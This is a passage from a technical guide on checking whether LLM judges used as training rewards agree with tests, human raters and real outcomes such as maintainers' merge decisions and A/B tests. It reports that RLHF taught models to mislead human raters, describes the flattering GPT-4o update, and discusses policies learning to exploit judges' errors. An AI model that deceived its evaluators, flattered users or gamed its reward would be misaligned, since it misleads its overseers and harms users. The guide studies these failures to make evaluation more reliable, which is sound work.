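Suppose two clinicians accept an answer and a third rejects it. The auditor holds out the third clinician and checks whether the judge or that clinician agrees more with the other two. If the judge accepts the answer, only the judge gets credit, because it agrees with the other two and the third clinician does not. If the judge rejects it, both get credit, because they disagree with the other two equally. The auditor then calculates the share of answers on which the judge did at least as well as the held-out clinician, and the share on which the clinician did at least as well as the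 judge.

Because the judge is cheaper than a person, Calderon and colleagues subtract a margin from the person's share before comparing the two. The margin is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the judge's share is 0.75 and an expert's is 0.85, the expert's drops to 0.65, and the judge beats the expert if its lead is statistically significant. A crowd worker's 0.85 would drop only to 0.75, which ties with the judge. The auditor repeats this for each annotator and corrects for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items.

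The test was applied to six models, including GPT-4o. In the main results on MT-Bench, where three experts agreed 66% of the time, no model beat any of the experts. GPT-4o failed even though it matched the majority label on 68% of the items.

Results also differed within a task. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on colour features but struggled with shape. A judge that scores several criteria therefore needs a separate test on each, because it could pass overall while doing badly on one of them.

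The original test requires the same annotators to label every item, which rules out much crowdsourced labeling. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement among the three labels falls. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works for more than two raters. By default, a judge passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error.

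Under the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. With each judge's best prompt, 95 passed. None of the judges passed on a persuasion task, where replacing one person with a judge lowered agreement from 0.31 to 0.18 or less.

One of the datasets, a collection of small photographs, came with correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could use them to check the test. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

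Passing the test means little when people hardly agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below that threshold.

Both tests were designed for people who want cheap labels, and their margins are lenient for a judge that will supply rewards. When a judge labels a fixed set of texts, its extra errors are limited to those texts, but in training the policy can learn to produce the outputs that the judge gets wrong.

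Passing also shows only that scores agree with human judgments on outputs like those in the sample. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) changed the spacing and indentation of texts but not the words, and some judges changed their verdicts. Most of their tests used only ten examples, enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

### When more than one label is defensible

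Sometimes raters disagree because the question has more than one reasonable answer. A chatbot's blunt reply may count as rude under one reading of the instructions and merely direct under another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan et al., 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It compares forced-choice labeling, where a rater picks one option, with response sets, where the rater selects every reasonable option, which can include both Yes and No.

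Forced choice loses the information that a rater considered both answers acceptable, and this can change which judge looks best. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are clearly rude or clearly polite and 40 are borderline. On the borderline replies, raters find both labels reasonable, but most choose "not rude" when they have to pick one. Judge A labels 57 of the clear replies correctly and calls all the borderline ones rude. Judge B labels only 51 of the clear replies correctly but calls all the borderline ones "not rude":

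| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear replies | 57 | 51 |
| Agreement with the majority under forced choice | 57% | 91% |
| Agreement when both labels count on borderline replies | 97% | 91% |

Under forced choice, judge B scores much higher, although it makes three times as many mistakes on the replies that have a right answer. Adding raters would not help, because the majority on the borderline replies would stay the same.

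A team that plans to train on the scores should still look at the borderline cases. Each of Judge A's verdicts on them is defensible, but using them as a reward would steer the policy away from every blunt reply. The team has to decide whether that is desirable, because it can't tell from the agreement figure.

### Developers' choices and judges' choices

Judges and people differ most when users choose between outputs in the middle of their own work. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with their TRACE framework in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*. The judges predicted which of two outputs a developer had picked in three settings: completing code in an editor, editing existing code on instruction, and getting help with code in a chat. Each setting had about 500 choices.

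The best judges were only 6 to 18 points above chance, even when counting only the verdicts that stayed the same after the experimenters swapped the two outputs. The table gives the best judge's accuracy with and without that restriction. As a check, the last row shows how often the majority of human annotators picked the same output as the developer.

| | Completion | Editing | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
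| Best judge, consistent verdicts only | 68.1% | 56.1% | 67.4% |
| Best judge, all examples | 60.8% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Majority of annotators (30 examples) | 83.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The second row can fall below 50% because it apparently counts inconsistent and invalid verdicts as wrong. On chat, Atla Selene 1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, was right in 67.4% of its consistent verdicts but in only 24.4% of all examples. These figures imply that 36% of its verdicts were valid and stayed the same after the swap. In training, the other 64% would also have produced rewards unless the developers filtered them out.

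The annotators' results suggest that developers' choices are partly predictable, but the estimates are imprecise because they come from only 30 examples. The 66.7% for editing has a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 81%, which is too wide to show that people beat the best judge at editing.

Mittal and colleagues then looked for criteria that people and judges weigh differently. They listed differences between outputs, such as clearer code or better error handling, and had a language model mark which output in each pair did better on each criterion. They fitted separate logistic regressions for the developers and for each judge to predict their choices from these marks. A larger coefficient means the criterion counted for more.

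Judges and developers weighted eight criteria significantly differently. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code did what it should, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In one pair of completions, the developer chose the version that set the first value of a result explicitly, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the more minimal version. Judges also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations and undervalued detail specific to the user's problem.

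Some of this gap may reflect information the judges lacked. A developer knows the team's conventions and what the next function has to do, but the text given to the judge may include neither. A policy trained on these scores would still learn what the judges reward, so in chat it would write longer explanations than developers want.

In GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations, professionals used explicit criteria to compare finished pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts about 66% of the time. The grader was about 5 points behind the experts, whereas in TRACE the best judge was 22 points behind the annotators on completion and 12 on chat.

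HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The grader decides whether an answer meets each one. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's decisions with physicians' using macro F1, which averages a score for "met" and a score for "not met" so that the more common label doesn't dominate. GPT-4.1 scored about 0.71 and beat the average physician in five of seven themes. The measures differ too much to rank the three benchmarks, but judges agreed most with people when the question was specific and judges and people had the same information.

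### When people are wrong as well

People can accept a wrong answer because it is convincing, and training can make wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) showed this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects people's preferences. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct on two kinds of task with known answers: questions about long texts (QuALITY) and programming problems (APPS).

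RLHF made the models better at convincing the participants but not at the tasks. The participants' false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on QuALITY and 18.3% on APPS. Nobody had trained the models to deceive, and on QuALITY the reward was based on ordinary preference data from Chatbot Arena.

Raters' mistakes undermine an audit most when the judge and the raters wrongly accept the same answers. Suppose a judge accepts 40 of 100 wrong answers, and raters accept 30 of those 40 but none of the other 70. The audit counts those 30 as good answers, which leaves 70 bad ones, of which the judge accepted 10. The judge's false-positive rate appears to be 14% when it is really 40%. A reward model trained on human preferences is especially likely to share people's weaknesses. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that shared bias limits every test that relies on human labels.

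The time limit is the main reason not to generalise from these experiments to every human audit. A programmer with an hour and a computer can run the code, and a reader with the source text can look up each claim. Stronger models may also make mistakes that are more or less convincing than those of 2024 models, so the increase may be larger or smaller for them.

More expert review can change human labels considerably. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a larger team of engineers found many flaws that the original reviewers had missed. Unlike the original reviewers, they also knew that a strong model had repeatedly failed the tasks they were checking.

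Auditors can give raters a reference solution, the source documents and a way to run code, and let them answer "cannot tell" when they run out of time. An assistant model that points out possible errors may also help, but it should differ from the judge, because related models often miss the same errors.

Auditors can also measure how easily raters are misled by including some outputs that the auditors already know are right or wrong. If raters accept 30% of the wrong ones, their approval of the remaining outputs is weak evidence that those are correct. Some of the known outputs should come from late in a comparable training run, because obvious mistakes by an untrained model would make the raters look more reliable than they are.

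### Where the comparison is feasible

Comparing scores with human judgments works best when qualified people can answer a narrow question in a few minutes. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether language models help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. For these requests, the judge only had to decide whether a response complied or refused. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, with pairwise κ values from 0.852 to 0.894. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reached κ values of 0.857 and 0.868 against the three people's consensus. Consensus labels contain fewer random errors than one person's, which makes the comparison slightly easier for the judges, but the judges' agreement with individual annotators was also high, between 0.804 and 0.922.

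Auditors can often divide a broad question into narrower ones and compare the judge with people on each. Clinicians may disagree about whether a medical answer is good overall but agree on whether it tells a patient with chest pain to seek emergency care. However, an answer can meet every criterion on the list and still be poor for a reason the list omits.

An expert may need days to check a long proof or a large software change, which limits an audit to a handful of examples. Some work also cannot be fully judged by reading it. A reviewer can judge whether a patch looks correct and readable, but the maintainers decide whether it suits the project when they merge or reject it, and people may have to use it before anyone can tell whether it solves the problem.

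## Comparing scores with real task outcomes

Tests and human ratings label work before anyone relies on it. In an outcome comparison, the auditor saves the judge's score, waits until people have used or rejected the work, and checks whether high-scoring work did better. Outcome labels come closest to what developers want, but they are scarce and slow to arrive, and they depend on much besides the quality of the work.

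### From an expert's decision to the wanted effect

After the judge has scored the patch for the hotel booking system, an auditor could observe any of four outcomes, listed here from closest to the score to furthest from it. The waiting times are rough estimates.

| Outcome | What the auditor observes | Typical wait | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's decision at the point of use | Whether a maintainer would add the patch to the code base as it stands | Minutes to hours | The maintainer's taste, and the lack of consequences if the decision is wrong |
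| Acceptance in practice | Whether the project merges the patch | Days to weeks | Corrections that people make before merging, reviewers' workload, the project's priorities |
| Survival | Whether the code is still in place months later, without a repair or a reversal | Months | Bad code survives if nobody uses it, and good code disappears when the product changes |
| The wanted effect | Whether double bookings stop | Weeks to years | Everything else that changes at the hotel in the meantime |

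Later outcomes are closer to the purpose of the patch, but they also have more possible causes besides the patch. Double bookings may stop because the summer season has ended. Random assignment deals with this problem. If a lottery decides which 50 of 100 hotels get the patch, the end of the season affects both groups alike, and a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the patch. Online services do the same in A/B tests, which randomly give each user one of two versions.

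A randomised trial can still give a biased estimate if people choose whether to take part and which tasks to include. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial of how much AI tools speed up open-source developers. For developers who had taken part in an earlier trial, it estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut. But as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains, some developers stayed away or held back tasks because they expected AI to speed those tasks up, so the true gain was probably larger. Many also ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure. METR had found in the earlier trial that developers' own estimates of the time they saved can be quite unreliable, so asking them is not a safe alternative.

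### Would maintainers merge code that passes the tests?

An expert's decision is the quickest of the four outcomes to collect, and METR has used it twice to audit test suites. An auditor could use the same method on an AI judge.

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* described a pilot with 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) and considered none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had gaps in the documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The reviewers guessed that the four would need 26 minutes of repair on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. Four pull requests are too few to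 estimate how often passing work is mergeable, because even if half of all passing pull requests were mergeable, a sample of four would contain none one time in 16.

The larger study followed in March 2026. METR recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and had them review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Five models wrote the code. The oldest was an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the 296 pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. A maintainer either accepted each pull request or requested changes and gave the main reason.

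The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches, a random half of the solutions the projects had originally merged. METR told them that some of the pull requests were written by humans, but not which ones. They may have guessed which, since AI-written code often has a recognisable style and the human patches were already part of the projects.

All these decisions were hypothetical. The maintainers worked in private copies of the old code and had no access to the automated checks that projects normally run on new code. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests and asked them not to penalise a patch for lacking tests of its own, which favoured the agents.

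### Dividing by the human baseline

Averaged over the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. Flaws in the tests do not explain all of this gap, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had previously merged.

METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%. A model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time gets a normalised score of 50%. The tests need no such correction, because all the human patches pass them. The two gaps METR reports imply average rates of about 57.6% for the tests and 22.7% for the maintainers:

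| | Pass the tests | Maintainers would merge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rates | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Divided by the human baseline | 57.6 / 1.00 = 57.6% | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 24.2 points |

In METR's summary, roughly half of the passing patches are unfit to merge, even after the correction. The share calculated from these averages is 42% (1 − 33.4/57.6).

The division is right if maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones and never accept bad ones. It also requires an accurate baseline, and 47 patches give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%. This uncertainty alone could put the normalised gap anywhere between 16 and 29 points, and METR's error bars don't include it. If some maintainers recognised the human patches and accepted them for that reason, the true baseline is lower and the gap smaller.

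A second measure makes it less likely that maintainers' fussiness about details explains the whole gap. Maintainers estimated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and rated about 85% of the human patches at least 80% of the way there. When METR counted every patch that reached 80% as a success, the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

### Why maintainers turned down passing code

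Maintainers rejected passing patches mainly because the patches did not fix the reported problem, broke other code, or were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches from it that failed to solve the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that respect. A policy trained on these tests would receive the full reward for every passing patch that the maintainers rejected.

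The comparison assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 of the issues, and on one issue (3.7%) they would have merged a failing patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and with only 27 issues the 95% interval is 0.1% to 19%. The result therefore doesn't contradict OpenAI's audit, which found material flaws, mostly overly strict tests, in about 16% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if maintainers would have merged 19% of all the failing patches, the normalised gap would still be about 12 points.

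The gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had a single reviewer, so one strict maintainer could account for much of the difference between projects. METR found weak signs that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference in growth rates was no longer significant when METR counted only models that had led the field at release.

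Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. Better prompting might remove many of the quality problems, and models newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet may do better. But an outcome-blind reward in training is also given for a single attempt, so the one-shot comparison is the relevant one for auditing training scores.

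### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Unlike a maintainer, who can see the finished code, reviewers of a research proposal have to predict how the work will turn out. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well they do this. In an earlier study, expert reviewers had scored ideas for new prompting techniques from researchers and from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas, 24 by the agent and 19 by people, to researchers who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

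The scores run from 1 to 10. Effectiveness means how well the method does against established alternatives. Reviewers had to guess this before the experiments. The last column gives the correlation between an idea's two scores.

| | Before the experiments | After the experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 0.17 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 0.02 |
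| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −0.09 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 0.16 |

Before the experiments, the AI ideas scored more than a point higher on effectiveness. Afterwards they scored lower, though with 43 ideas that difference was not statistically significant. The AI ideas' scores also fell more steeply, and this difference was significant on all four measures common to both rounds of review.

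The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. Those who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work and rated how exciting it would then be. Reviewers who also saw the results noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small gains. The researchers who ran the experiments changed some details. In six AI projects they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six did not change the conclusion.

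The near-zero correlations are uncertain. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54, and disagreement among reviewers pushes the measured value towards zero. The second score is also still an opinion, although the reviewers had experimental results to inform it. The drop in the AI ideas' scores is more reliable. A reward model fitted to the first round of scores would have learned to favour AI-style proposals that turned out no better than the others. Si and colleagues suggest fitting such models to the results of past experiments instead.

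### Users liked the update that OpenAI withdrew

Real users can also mislead an audit. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy.

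The model did well on most offline evaluations, and in an A/B test the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process and released the model based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage. Part of the reward came from the same kind of feedback, so the test could not show whether the responses users approved of also benefited them. The test was also too short-term. In an announcement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

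OpenAI published no measurements with this account and called its explanation an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the button data contributed. The case does show that an A/B test with real users can favour a model that its developer withdraws days later.

### When a higher score doesn't bring a better outcome

In medicine, a surrogate is a quick measurement, such as a blood test, used in place of an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as survival. A surrogate can correlate with survival across patients and still be useless for choosing a drug, because a drug may improve the blood test without prolonging life. Similarly, a judge's score can correlate with real task outcomes, but training a model on that score may raise it without improving those outcomes.

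Suppose a support chatbot answers 1,000 questions, half of them easy and half hard. A judge gives detailed replies a score of 1 and short replies a score of 0. Customers with easy questions get their problem solved 90% of the time and customers with hard questions 30% of the time, and the length of the reply makes no difference. But the chatbot happens to write most of its detailed replies to easy questions:

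| Problems solved | Detailed replies (score 1) | Short replies (score 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 360 of 400 | 90 of 100 |
| Hard questions | 30 of 100 | 120 of 400 |
| All questions | 390 of 500 (78%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

An auditor who compared scores with outcomes would find that high-scoring replies solve the problem almost twice as often as low-scoring ones. After training on the score, the chatbot gives every question a detailed reply. Its average score doubles from 0.5 to 1, but it still solves 600 of the 1,000 problems. It would solve fewer if long replies confused a few customers.

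In this example, the auditor could have found the problem by comparing replies to equally difficult questions, but in practice nobody can list everything that affects both the score and the outcome. A more direct approach is to check whether past changes to the system that raised the score also improved the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out what this requires for companies that want to release changes to AI products without an A/B test. Each change provides one data point, made up of its effects on the score and on the outcome. Auditors cannot replace these data points with measurements of how well a judge agrees with people on individual outputs.

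The comparison requires several past experiments, and their measured effects on both the score and the outcome are noisy. In one of Schultzberg's worked cases, the true effects have a squared correlation of 0.6, so effects on the score account for 60% of the variation in effects on the outcome. Noise in the score multiplies this figure by 0.8 and noise in the outcome by 0.5, so the company would see only 0.24 in its records. A weak relationship in past data may therefore partly reflect small experiments. But even when the true relationship is strong, few decisions can be made on the score alone. In the same case, a company that accepts at most a 10% risk of deciding wrongly could use the score to release 14% of its changes and drop another 6%, but would still have to test the other 80%.

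The judge adds its own error to a comparison of two versions if it is more accurate on one than on the other. Suppose a change raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. If the judge accepts 90% of good replies and 5% of bad ones in both versions, its acceptance rate rises from 58.55% to 60.25%. If it accepts only 87% of the good replies in the new version, the rate falls to 58.30%, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of 0.25 points. Adding test questions would reduce the uncertainty around that figure but not correct it. Training against a judge tends to cause the opposite error, where the score overstates the gain.

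The hardest condition to meet when auditing a training signal is that past changes resemble the next one. A training run counts as a single change, so few teams will have many to compare. Prompt edits are more common, but they were not optimised against the judge over hundreds of steps, so a relationship between scores and outcomes that holds for them may not hold in training.

### Judge scores and A/B tests

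The most favourable evidence comes from the digital bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares successive versions of a chatbot that answers questions about undelivered bank cards. Versions with fewer failures according to LLM judges also had higher customer satisfaction. The two best versions cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points relative to the first version. Another version hardly improved on the judges' criteria and brought almost no gain in satisfaction.

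These are the company's own data. The bank had also used the judges' scores to discard weak versions, so nobody knows how customers would have responded to them. The later versions could also do more, such as order a replacement card without human help, which may have raised both the scores and customer satisfaction. The judges helped guide engineers as they edited prompts and added tools, but this doesn't show whether the scores would have stayed reliable under reinforcement learning.

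In other settings the relationship is weak. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline changes from an archive of headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clear each headline was about what readers would get. Changes in this rating explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks, even though both were measured fairly precisely. GPT-4o-mini was not asked to predict clicks, so the result doesn't show how well LLM judges work in general. It illustrates that a well-measured quality can be nearly unrelated to the outcome a business tracks.

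*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash as a judge by having it predict the winners of real A/B tests from screenshots of the two versions of each web page. On 330 tests, its κ with the recorded winners was only 0.141. Of those winners, 44% came from tests without a statistically significant result. On the tests with significant results, κ was 0.108, with an interval that included zero.

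When Dooskin counted only the half of the tests where repeated verdicts mostly agreed, κ on significant results rose to 0.311. A follow-up on new tests, limited to unanimous verdicts, gave a κ of −0.100, but its 33 predictions were too few to be conclusive. The negative findings are somewhat more credible because Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells a product that makes such predictions.

The 15 human experts in the same study agreed with one another reasonably well (κ of 0.53) but predicted the winners no better than chance. Differently configured AI judges agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.88 but with the outcomes at about 0.2. People and AI judges may share mistaken ideas of what makes a page work, which can be detected only by comparing their judgments with the outcomes.

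An A/B test can also show that a system helps users without showing whether outputs with higher scores help more. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test with tens of millions of members of a streaming service. Some members saw explanations of why the service recommended a title, written by a system that its developers had checked with a judge, and the others saw none. The explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2% and sessions in which members found something to watch by 0.3%. The test compared explanations with no explanations, so its results don't show whether explanations that scored higher worked better than those that scored lower.

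Users may also behave differently with a new model. Someone who finds that a chatbot writes good routine emails may start asking it for difficult reports, and its success rate may then fall even though it has improved. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) analyses this effect and concludes that models may rank differently on a fixed set of prompts than in an A/B test. An auditor should therefore record what people asked for as well as how well the model did it.

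### What a small or late sample can settle

Comparing scores with outcomes is practical when results arrive within days or weeks, can be clearly traced to one output, and are common enough to count. Support tickets qualify because the auditor can check whether the customer returns within a week. Pull requests and forecasts about events with fixed dates also qualify. Medical advice and research proposals mostly don't, so the auditor may have to settle for an expert's decision at the point of use.

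A small sample can refute a strong claim, but confirming one takes a larger sample. Suppose a team believes that at least 90% of the patches its judge scores above 0.9 are ready to merge. If maintainers would merge only 12 of 20 randomly chosen ones, the team can drop the claim, because a result that bad would occur less than once in a thousand samples if the claim were true. But if they would merge 18 of the 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Also, if none of 30 outputs causes serious harm, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%.

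Small samples can't reliably detect modest improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new chatbot solves 62% of problems instead of 60%, a team needs more than 9,000 users in each arm of an A/B test. Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 80 users per arm. A small sample is therefore more useful for finding out why high-scoring work fails, as METR did by asking maintainers for reasons, than for choosing between two similar judges.

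When outcomes are slow to arrive, the auditor has to save each output with its score and the versions of the judge and policy before anyone knows how the work turned out. The team should also use and follow up on some randomly chosen outputs that the judge rejected, because otherwise it will never learn which of them would have succeeded. Schultzberg similarly argues that companies that release changes on scores alone stop measuring outcomes for those changes. To notice when the score no longer predicts results, they have to keep sending a random share of the changes to A/B tests.

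When results are slow to arrive, the team may have already replaced the policy that produced the work. The team can no longer use the results to protect that training run, but it can use them to reject the judge for the next run or, with enough labels, to recalibrate the judge's scores.

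## What a disagreement means

When an auditor compares a judge's scores with tests, human judgments or real outcomes, the judge and the reference will conflict on some outputs. The reference is often at fault, so not every conflict is the judge's error. Zhang adjudicated apparent false positives on MBPP and found that only about half were really wrong code. The auditor needs to know what caused a conflict, because retraining a judge to match a faulty test makes the judge worse.

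### Five explanations for one conflict

Suppose the judge scores a patch for the hotel booking system 0.9, but the patch fails one of the tests. There are five possible explanations:

| Explanation | At the hotel | What would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is wrong | Two guests can still book the same room | An expert runs the patch and reproduces the double booking | Repair the judge: its prompt, the information it receives, or the model |
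| The reference is wrong | The test expects an error message that the bug report never mentions | An expert confirms that the patch works and traces the failure to the test | Repair the test and rerun it on every output |
| The two measure different things | The judge scored readability and the test checked behaviour | An expert who answers the two questions separately agrees with both verdicts | Decide which question matters and rewrite the specification |
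| There is no single right answer | The report doesn't say whether a guest may arrive on the day another leaves | Experts still disagree after discussing the case, or accept both answers | Keep the distribution of labels |
| One measurement is unstable | The judge returns 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 on three runs, or the test depends on the server's clock | A repeat on the same patch gives a different result | Average several repeats, or remove the source of variation |

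The wrong remedy for a disagreement can do harm. Averaging ten runs of a judge that misapplies its instructions makes the score more stable but doesn't correct the error. If experts have to agree on one answer when two are defensible (the rating indeterminacy described earlier), the label looks more certain than it is. The auditor can instead record the share of experts who accept the patch, such as 0.6 if six of ten do, and compare the judge's score with that. But experts may also disagree because one has overlooked a bug, so they should discuss the case before the auditor concludes that both answers are defensible.

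### A wrong verdict or a wrong specification

Gupta and Joshi distinguish a verifier's errors from errors in the specification, which states what the verifier should check. A better judge fixes only the verifier's errors. Suppose a checklist for medical answers includes the line "advises the patient to see a doctor", and an answer tells someone with crushing chest pain to make an appointment for next week. A judge that marks the line as met has applied it correctly, and a stronger judge would do the same, so fixing the error requires changing the line.

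An auditor can distinguish a judge's error from a flawed specification by asking an expert whether the answer meets the checklist line as written and whether the advice is good. If the expert says the answer doesn't meet the line, the judge's verdict was wrong. If the answer meets the line but the advice is bad, the specification is wrong. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers on each checklist line, so that a team can see which lines to rewrite.

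A specification can also leave out something that the human raters knew. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared LLM judges with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. On essays by English learners, human raters' scores put 36.3% of cases in the top two of five levels, but Jev and three LLM judges put at most 4.2% there. The raters had the benchmark's own instructions, while the judges had a rewritten rubric, so the judges may have lacked some of the raters' conventions. Rao and Callison-Burch formed this explanation after inspecting the errors, and it doesn't fit the Decider, which used the same rewritten rubric and in one configuration was about as accurate as the raters. Giving the judges sample essays for each level would test the explanation.

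The same essays show that a minor choice about how to round the reference labels can make a judge look biased. Averaging the raters' scores put 46.8% of the labels exactly halfway between two levels. Another configuration of the Decider scored essays 0.46 levels below the labels on average when Rao and Callison-Burch rounded these up, but the difference disappeared when they rounded them down.

### Adjudicating a conflict

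The auditor starts adjudication by rerunning the tests in a fresh environment and running the judge again with the same prompt. This takes little effort and can remove some cases before an expert sees them. In a spot check by Rao and Callison-Burch, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict on only 71 of 82 cases when run twice. Two runs aren't enough to rule out instability. A judge that accepts an output 80% of the time will give the same verdict in 68% of pairs of runs and in about a third of sets of five runs.

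A judge that repeats the same verdict can still be wrong. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge 250 answers ten times each, under three prompts. On the 150 answers from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent verdicts, because a model that misjudged an answer once usually misjudged it again. Rewording the prompt is therefore a harder test of a judge than running the same prompt again.

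The auditor then checks whether the disagreements cluster by task type, programming language, output length or test file. If most come from one test file, repairing that file may resolve them. *OSReward* (2026) compared judges' verdicts on agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers with the verdicts of three benchmarks' checking programs. Agreement varied much more by platform than by judge. For the best judges, it came close to 90% on phones and within about 6 points of that on the web, but was much lower on desktops.

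This pattern could come from lenient judges or faulty desktop checks, so it narrows the possible causes without showing which side is wrong. *OSReward* attributes the disagreement mainly to the judges, which accepted failed runs, especially long ones. It also notes that the checking programs make mistakes, so the judges' true accuracy is probably somewhat higher than the agreement rates.

For the remaining conflicts, an expert examines the output without seeing either verdict, using the tools needed to test it, such as a working copy of the booking system. The auditor should mix in some outputs on which the judge and the reference agree, so the expert can't assume every case is disputed. After writing down a verdict, the expert uses the judge's explanation and the failed test to identify the cause of the disagreement. If this evidence changes the expert's mind, the auditor keeps both the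 original and revised verdicts.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine failures, successes that the checker rejected, broken tasks, and cases that the evidence can't settle. Two language models labelled 150 runs. Two groups of people then independently relabelled all 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 of the 76 on which they agreed, without seeing the earlier labels. The other 46 labels are the least secure because they rest only on the two models' agreement.

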